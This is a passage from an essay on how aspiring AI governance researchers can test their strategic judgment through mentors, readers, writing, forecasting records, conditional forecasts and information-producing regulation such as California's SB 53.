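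The two were closer than they sounded, because Shah didn't want beginners to obey every expert either. In an example from his FAQ, an expert, Alice, tells a newcomer, Bob, that the most valuable topic is probably the robustness of neural networks. Shah advised Bob to work out for himself how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI, after which he might reasonably choose another topic. Shah explained that Alice had given Bob about five minutes, whereas he thought Shevlane's mentors were giving hours of repeated feedback. A researcher who emails ten ideas to a busy professor probably gets something closer to Alice's five minutes.

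### What mentors can and can't judge

Relying on mentors assumes that they know better. In 2025 Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), warned people against assuming this about him. Audiences at his talks often ask whether interpretability will help, or whether it matters if some companies ignore safety, and he thinks they take his answers too seriously. He considers research skill moderate evidence of strategic skill, but far from sufficient. Interpretability researchers get plenty of feedback from experiments, and some who thrive on it may form bad opinions about the long term and never correct them because nothing proves them wrong. Strategy also requires knowledge that interpretability researchers aren't hired for, such as how governments will behave and which companies will get to powerful AI first. This fits what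 Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which is skill in some parts of a job but not in others.

A commenter who works in AI policy agreed, but thought it depended heavily on the kind of research. The commenter suggested that interpretability might be especially poor training for strategy because its feedback is so good, while people who study politics or AI's effects on society get used to working without good feedback. Nanda asked how the commenter could tell who was good at strategy in fields where nobody finds out who was right. The commenter pointed to people who had influenced major policies, such as American export controls, or had spotted an important idea years before others. Nanda answered that political influence is a very different skill, and that spotting ideas early is just a good forecasting record. Forecasting records are therefore the most promising check on a mentor,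 but few mentors have one.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a better reason to listen to prominent researchers, which is that they see confidential information and can talk to well-connected people. This access tends to improve their strategic views even if they aren't good strategists, though people also try harder to persuade them. He suggested asking researchers whether they put much effort into strategy, since many will readily say that they don't.

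Mentors, like everyone else in the field, formed their judgment with little feedback on the things that matter most, and they now train beginners to share it. If they all learned from each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a researcher has no idea whether a policy would help, and asks three mentors who are each right 70% of the time. If the mentors reach their views independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If all three are repeating the same former teacher, it is only 70%. Even if there is only a 50% chance that they are repeating the teacher, it is about 76%, so the second and third opinions add very little.

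Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where this kind of dependence seems likely. Funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and many are friends, partners or former colleagues, so they can mistake groupthink for truth. The article is mostly about technical research, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is part of the network the article criticises. AI governance also has the opposite problem, since Muehlhauser found very little consensus among its veterans. If they disagree about whether faster AI progress is dangerous, a beginner who defers to a mentor on that question will get an answer that depends on which mentor had a place free.

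Mentors are much more reliable on smaller questions, where someone can check their answers. A mentor who thinks a project repeats old work can name the earlier paper. Both people can see an error in a calculation, and if the mentor can't follow a draft, other readers probably can't either. A mentor who has worked in a ministry can often tell whether a proposal bears on any decision the ministry is about to make. Most of the reasons Shah gave for beginners' bad ideas concern these smaller questions, so they are good reasons to accept a mentor's corrections but weaker reasons to adopt the mentor's view of which policies would make the world safer.

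Good mentors are also scarce. Brundage (2024), who managed a policy research team at OpenAI when he wrote his career advice, had the impression that AI policy had too few senior researchers who could mentor and too many junior applicants who needed supervision. The shortage is worse in macrostrategy, which covers the biggest questions, such as which risks to prioritise and what a good future would look like. According to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, probably only dozens of people do this work full-time with a focus on AI. Newcomers won't always find anyone more experienced to ask, and they often can't check their conclusions against reality.

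### Readers who would have to act

A researcher can also get corrections from the people the work is for. Akash (2024), in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*, drew on supervising fellows at ERA, a Cambridge programme, and described a common failure: spending months on a 20- to 50-page paper, then finding that nobody needed it to make a decision. Akash advised naming specific people the work should affect, such as officials at a particular agency, and talking to some of them before starting. The researcher could also send a one- or two-page outline to about ten people, saying whether to comment on the whole direction or on a single argument. One commenter thought it wouldn't be crazy to spend half the project talking to people, first to learn the readers' constraints, then to refine the ideas, and finally to get somebody to use them.

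Publishing a paper is probably not enough to reach these readers. Under the forum post *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn’t seem sufficiently focused on impact*, a commenter who helps organisations set up AI governance estimated from experience that "roughly 0%" of decision-makers read academic research. They rely on staff, consultants, newsletters and conferences. As a PhD student, the commenter got university money to show a poster to 35 people at an academic conference. A year later, the same fund refused to pay for a trip to present research to government decision-makers because the event didn't count as an academic conference.

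An official who would have to carry out a proposal can say within an hour that the agency lacks the legal power, or that it has six inspectors and would need forty. Few academic mentors know this. But officials mostly judge whether a proposal is feasible, which doesn't reduce uncertainty about whether it would help or harm. They also prefer proposals that fit this year's agenda. Akash thought work with no current audience could still be worthwhile, because governments may suddenly become much more worried about AI and have only weeks to find a plan. He added that some projects are worth doing just to build the researcher's own expertise, and Dafoe thought most of the value lay in that expertise.

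### Writing the argument down

Writing can reveal mistakes before anyone else reads the work. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Holden Karnofsky describes writing about questions so vaguely defined that he couldn't tell when he had finished. (These "wicked problems" are different from Hogarth's wicked learning environments.) In 2007, he and his GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld had spent a year choosing charities to recommend. They agreed that he would write a page explaining that GiveWell identifies the most cost-effective charities, but as he typed, he realised that it didn't. They hadn't compared their charities with cancer research, for example, and were less confident in their understanding of their top choice than of two charities they ranked below it.

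He then tried a scrupulously honest version: they had emailed 107 organisations, 59 had replied, and they had liked one of the 12 finalists best. This was so weak that he couldn't see why anyone would read it. He settled on claiming that the recommended charities had verifiable evidence of impact, and set out to confirm that 48 others had nothing comparable on their websites. He checked six in the first hour. Two weeks later he had checked only ten more.

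Karnofsky said he and Hassenfeld shared many premises, so the claim sounded fine in conversation but did not hold up when he wrote it for strangers. A mentor and student who have worked together for years also share many premises, so the student may learn more from explaining an argument to someone in another field.

In later advice, Karnofsky suggested asking how hard it would be for a critic to show that a conclusion is well off in some direction, or much less certain than the writer claims. He recalled that GiveWell became more successful once its staff could answer donors' questions for an hour and show that better answers would take perhaps 10 to 100 more hours. He recommended having someone review a full outline before writing and confirm that the piece would be valuable if every point held up. He also advised stopping often to ask a colleague whether the plan still made sense, and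 to estimate when the work would be done at the current pace. Hassenfeld always wanted to be much less thorough than Karnofsky did, and they usually ended up at about three times what Hassenfeld wanted and a third of what Karnofsky had planned.

These habits catch gaps in an argument within days, but the argument can still be wrong once the gaps are fixed. Karnofsky now thinks GiveWell's 2007 recommendations were pretty bad, and none of its top charities from that year was still on the list a few years later. GiveWell could improve its choices partly because other people were running trials of bed nets and medicines, but someone writing about an AI treaty has no such trials to draw on.

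### Working inside

Researchers can learn some of the missing facts by working inside a government or an AI company. Brundage thought many AI policy papers fail because of timing. Some come too early and are too abstract to inform a decision, and others are specific enough but come out after the decision. Insiders can more easily see a decision coming. People at companies know more about the newest systems and people in government know more about which policies are feasible, while outsiders have more freedom to choose their topics and to publish. Outsiders can partly catch up by trying new AI systems themselves and by writing short, informal pieces that get quick reactions. Brundage also advised waiting before answering criticism, because feedback that first seemed wrong to him often turned out to have some truth in it.

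Government work may also help with circularity. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes it as highly collaborative, with colleagues who hold different worldviews. A congressional aide from the other party won't share a researcher's assumptions about AI and has no reason to hold back criticism of them. But insiders also absorb their employer's view of what is reasonable. After a few years at an AI company, a researcher may find it hard to tell whether they hold a view because of something they learned there or because they got used to it.

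### How long to prepare

In his 2021 post *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser thought that newcomers should choose jobs largely for what they would learn, since nobody knew which goals were worth pursuing. They should also build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service, so they could use it once the field knew what to do. He thought people who wanted to do strategy research should usually first study many topics, talk at length with veterans, and work in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Alternatively, they could take a narrow question from someone who already had that background.

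He wanted people to be ready for an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years when people might make the decisions that matter most. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Many of those decisions would fall to national security and technology officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to companies with very large computing resources. He cautioned that some of the most important decisions might come earlier.

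Crunch time may have begun near the start of that range. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, a 2026 introduction to an interview with Ajeya Cotra, described it as "arguably here now". Writing for OpenAI, Chris Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in what those requirements contain. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, written in February 2026, Miles Brundage repeated his advice from late 2024 that people who could help should do so now or within months, rather than plan for impact several years later. He had wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025 and thought the field had lost a lot of valuable time.

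If crunch time began in 2025 and lasts 2 to 15 years, it will end between 2027 and 2040. Someone who starts a five-year PhD now will finish around the end of 2031, which might be eight years before crunch time ends or more than four years after. Even Shah's three years of deference would last until late 2029. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest. A senior official can already influence decisions and has little reason to spend years on more credentials, while a new graduate gives up much less influence by training first.

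Muehlhauser's advice therefore still seems reasonable for many graduates, but they should probably look for training that is useful along the way, such as a year in a regulator's office, rather than only at the end. For macrostrategy, 80,000 Hours suggests first spending 10 or 20 hours on a small question. It also suggests trying technical safety or AI governance research before applying for macrostrategy jobs, because the topics in those fields are more concrete and the feedback is better.

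## Using forecasts and early evidence to test judgment

Newcomers who can't judge a mentor's strategic advice can ask for the mentor's forecasting record and start building their own. Forecasts about the next year or two can be checked within a single job, and whether they come true doesn't depend on anyone's taste in research. But forecasters get this feedback only if they write forecasts that someone else could mark right or wrong.

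### From a strategic claim to a score

A researcher might believe that incident reporting makes AI companies more careful. They could hold this belief for a whole career, because almost anything a company does is compatible with it. To test it, they have to state an event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. For example, they might give a 30% chance that by 31 December 2028 at least two of today's five largest AI developers will have delayed a model's release because of a problem they had reported to a regulator. The rule could be that only a company's own public statement counts and that a named colleague settles unclear cases.

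The forecast is much narrower than the belief. Companies might become more careful without announcing a delay, so the forecast could be wrong even if the belief is true. Making several forecasts from the same belief reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Vague forecasts are worse, because nobody can score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gave the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Forecasts without probabilities can be scored, but the score is hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be poor for predictions made at 90%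 confidence and about right for predictions made at 50%.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and so on. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

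Lower is better. Someone with perfect foresight would average 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened.

If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A useful forecaster also separates the events that will happen from those that won't, which forecasters call resolution. The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution.

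A small number of forecasts is weak evidence of how well calibrated a researcher is. A perfectly calibrated researcher who makes 20 independent forecasts at 70% should expect 14 to come true, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, which is two forecasts either way. The chance of exactly 12 coming true is 11% for this researcher and 12% for someone whose 70% forecasts were really coin flips, so that result barely helps to tell them apart.

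A researcher who makes five such forecasts a year would need four years to collect those 20, and 16 years to collect the 80 that would halve the standard error. Real forecasts are often less informative than these because they aren't independent. Ten forecasts about American AI bills might all depend on one election.

### What funders' records contain

A large funder can collect forecasts much faster than one researcher can. Open Philanthropy's staff started recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions while investigating grants. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 743 as true or false. The predictions covered all the funder's causes, including farm animals and vaccines, so they are only indirect evidence about its judgment on AI.

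The average Brier score was 0.217. About half the predicted events happened, so always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. Miscalibration added only 0.004 to that baseline, and resolution took off 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. Staff had a good sense of how uncertain they were but weren't very good at telling which grants would meet their milestones. Muehlhauser thought this was because people can become calibrated through training and reflection, whereas resolution takes research into each question, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer on them would be worth it.

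Events that staff had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such predictions. Prieto wrote in a comment that pooling all the probability groups still gave only weak evidence of overconfidence.

The person who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, which makes it easy to be generous about unclear cases. Some predictions were about the opinions of Open Philanthropy, the funder, or of experts it trusted. Examples include an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Predicting these correctly helps with budgeting, but the predictions can come true even if the funder and the expert share a mistaken theory.

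The funder doesn't seem to have published a later accuracy review. GiveWell did a similar review of 198 resolved forecasts, out of 660 it made about grants between 2021 and 2023. It found its score reasonable but thought it had a lot of work to do before forecasting was really useful. Longview Philanthropy also makes quantitative predictions about its grants but doesn't seem to have published how they turned out.

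### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project has a more relevant public record, because it forecasts AI itself. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. The forecasters estimated how fast each of 15 quantities had moved relative to the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

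Some of the scenario's predictions were close, and others were far off. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%.

The overall grade depended on choices that the forecasters made afterwards. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace their model had implied, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. In the comments, AI Futures Project staff added that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which arguably made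 one of the grades too harsh. These choices are reasonable and openly explained, but a grade is easier to trust when forecasters fix the method before they see the results.

The scenario scored better in later gradings. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

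That is strong evidence against the old model. If a rival model had given the speed-up a 40% chance, its odds relative to the old one should now be more than ten times higher. In response, all the forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. However, METR's figure was a rough estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

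Feedback within three months is unusually quick for AI strategy, but this feedback was about how fast AI is improving. The project also recommends pausing frontier AI development, and that recommendation could be wrong even if every date it forecasts is right.

### Does short-range skill last for decades?

Much AI strategy depends on events further away than any of these, or on how governments will respond to them. *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and drew geopolitical conclusions from it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged one of the essay's eight major predictions clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. It judged the other three on track, though they could still fail.

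Muehlhauser had hoped to use old forecasts to learn how accurate people are when predicting ten or more years ahead. He found a few systematic studies and commissioned another, but learned little from them. Many forecasts were vague or had no probabilities attached. Some concerned quantities that nobody had reliably measured by the due date. The forecasts usually couldn't be compared with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasters were skilful or had picked easy questions.

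The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project covered only the next one to six months. His earlier study of political experts included questions about the next 25 years, but the "long-term" results he reported in 2005 were mostly for three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing others repeat the claim.

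Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Long-range forecasting skill may therefore exist in some subjects and not others. Nuclear proliferation and national borders both change slowly, so they are probably a poor guide to AI.

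Open Philanthropy's longer forecasts were about as accurate as its shorter ones, but this is weaker evidence of long-range accuracy than it seems, because only 13% looked four or more years ahead and Prieto suspected that staff had avoided long-range questions that seemed especially hard. A good record on two-year forecasts is a reason to listen to someone about the next two years, but nobody has shown that it is much of a reason to trust their forecasts for 2050.

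### Forecasting whether a policy helps

A researcher who correctly predicts that a law will pass has shown that they understand the legislature, but not that the law will help. They can get closer to judging whether a policy would help by making conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe if countries sign a safety treaty and the chance if they don't.

Subtracting the forecast risk of catastrophe with a treaty from the forecast risk without one can give the wrong estimate of the treaty's effect. In an invented example, half of 200 possible futures include a frightening AI accident. Governments usually sign a treaty after an accident and seldom sign one otherwise. The treaty halves the risk of catastrophe whether or not there has been an accident.

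| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 80 futures, 10% risk | 20 futures, 20% risk |
| No accident | 10 futures, 1% risk | 90 futures, 2% risk |
| All futures | 90 futures, 9.0% risk | 110 futures, 5.3% risk |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a 9% chance of catastrophe with a treaty and about 5% without one. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who took the difference as the treaty's effect would oppose a treaty that halves the risk. Asking separately about futures with and without an accident would remove the error in this example. Real cases have many such common causes, and forecasters may not think of them all.

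Grants have the same problem. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* points out that a donation is itself evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor wouldn't have funded a project they expected to fail. An employee of FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, wrote the post. The tool tries to estimate the donation's effects, including how other funders would react.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied the tool to 18 AI safety proposals in 2026, at three levels of funding each, for a total cost of $57. As a proxy for impact, it forecast whether a named outsider would take some costly, publicly documented action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. Four of the results give an idea of the range:

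| Group | Event by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
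| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

FutureSearch warns that donors shouldn't rank the groups by these gains, because a parliamentarian's signature and a policy document aren't worth the same. The strict rules also keep some probabilities low for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, FutureSearch wrote that many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, and that the hard part is getting two of them to acknowledge it in an official evaluation.

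The forecasts also depend on which tool makes them. For a group called GPAI Policy Lab, FutureSearch's tool gave an 11% chance of success with no donation, and a general-purpose Claude agent gave 28%. This 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected a $2.47 million donation to add. FutureSearch reports that its tool has beaten leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but it won't have all the results for these questions until the end of 2028. Even then, donors will see how each project turned out at only one level of funding.

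A funder could get better evidence of what its grants cause by holding a lottery among applicants close to its funding threshold. Any later difference between winners and losers would then be due to the grants or to luck, and luck would be a poor explanation if the lottery were large enough. This could work for fellowships and small research grants, but not for treaties.

### When a model replaces the observation

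Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run (the first and largest stage of building a model). The next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

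The figure is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. In the model, more weight went to Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimated that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

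No one has observed any of these delays or ever will, because no one can see what would have happened if Anthropic had trained its model on schedule. Agreement between modellers adds little evidence when they use the same model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That roughly fits Lifland's figures, but both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model.

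A forecast can depend heavily on a single assumption. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slower to learn whether a measured improvement has real value. That change moved the projected date when AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything by twenty months, from June 2027 to February 2029. With a shift that large, an estimate of 2 or 3 days looks far too precise.

That comparison is a little unfair to Lifland, because the effect of a delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, and some errors that affect both runs cancel out. His estimate seems good enough to support the claim that delaying training by six weeks gains far less than six weeks, but not to distinguish with much confidence between 2 days and 10. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, so a small number suits its argument, though it estimated a larger effect for the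 14-day wait.

Anthropic could replace part of the calculation with measurements. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers lose little time during waiting periods because they carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The company could check this by randomly assigning teams to get the new model on day 14 or day 28 and comparing their progress in between. It would still have to calculate the effect on superintelligence, but would rely on one fewer guess.

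### Policies that produce evidence

Governments can build this kind of learning into regulation. They can require companies to test models before release and disclose how much time and access the testers had. They can collect information on how people use the models after release and what goes wrong. They can also protect outside researchers, who risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they break a model's safeguards to study them. In May 2024, 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection.

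A government can also commit to a response before it sees the evidence, much as a good forecaster commits to a prediction before knowing the outcome. For example, it could decide that if a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer must fix the problem before selling it. People who disagree about whether any model will soon reach that point can still agree on the rule.

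Asking for evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation for years. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues warn that high demands for evidence can also delay action on AI. The danger seems especially serious because AI companies hold much of the relevant information. If legislators wait for proof of harm, a company can lower its risk of being regulated by measuring less.

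Acting on weak evidence is also risky, since a badly chosen rule could make things worse. Rules that mainly produce information are a sensible place to start because they restrict companies less and improve later decisions. They help less against a catastrophe that comes without smaller incidents first.

California has been testing this approach since January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. So far the public has learned almost nothing from the reports about whether such rules work, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Nobody collected comparable reports before the law, so there will be no earlier year to compare with the summary.

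In later summaries, a rising count of reports could mean more danger or more candour. Officials could partly separate the two by checking the reports against incidents that outsiders find independently. If companies file 60 reports in one year, and outsiders find 20 incidents, 15 of which are among the reports, then companies seem to be reporting about 75% of incidents, which implies about 80 in total. If they file 120 reports the next year, and these include 18 of the 20 incidents that outsiders find, the reporting rate is about 90% and the total about 133. Reports have doubled, but incidents have risen by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase comes from companies reporting a larger share of incidents.

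With 20 incidents, the 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, the same as for the researcher's 20 forecasts. The 75% is probably also too high, because the incidents outsiders can find are the hardest for companies to hide. Only the state's staff can do the matching while the reports stay confidential.
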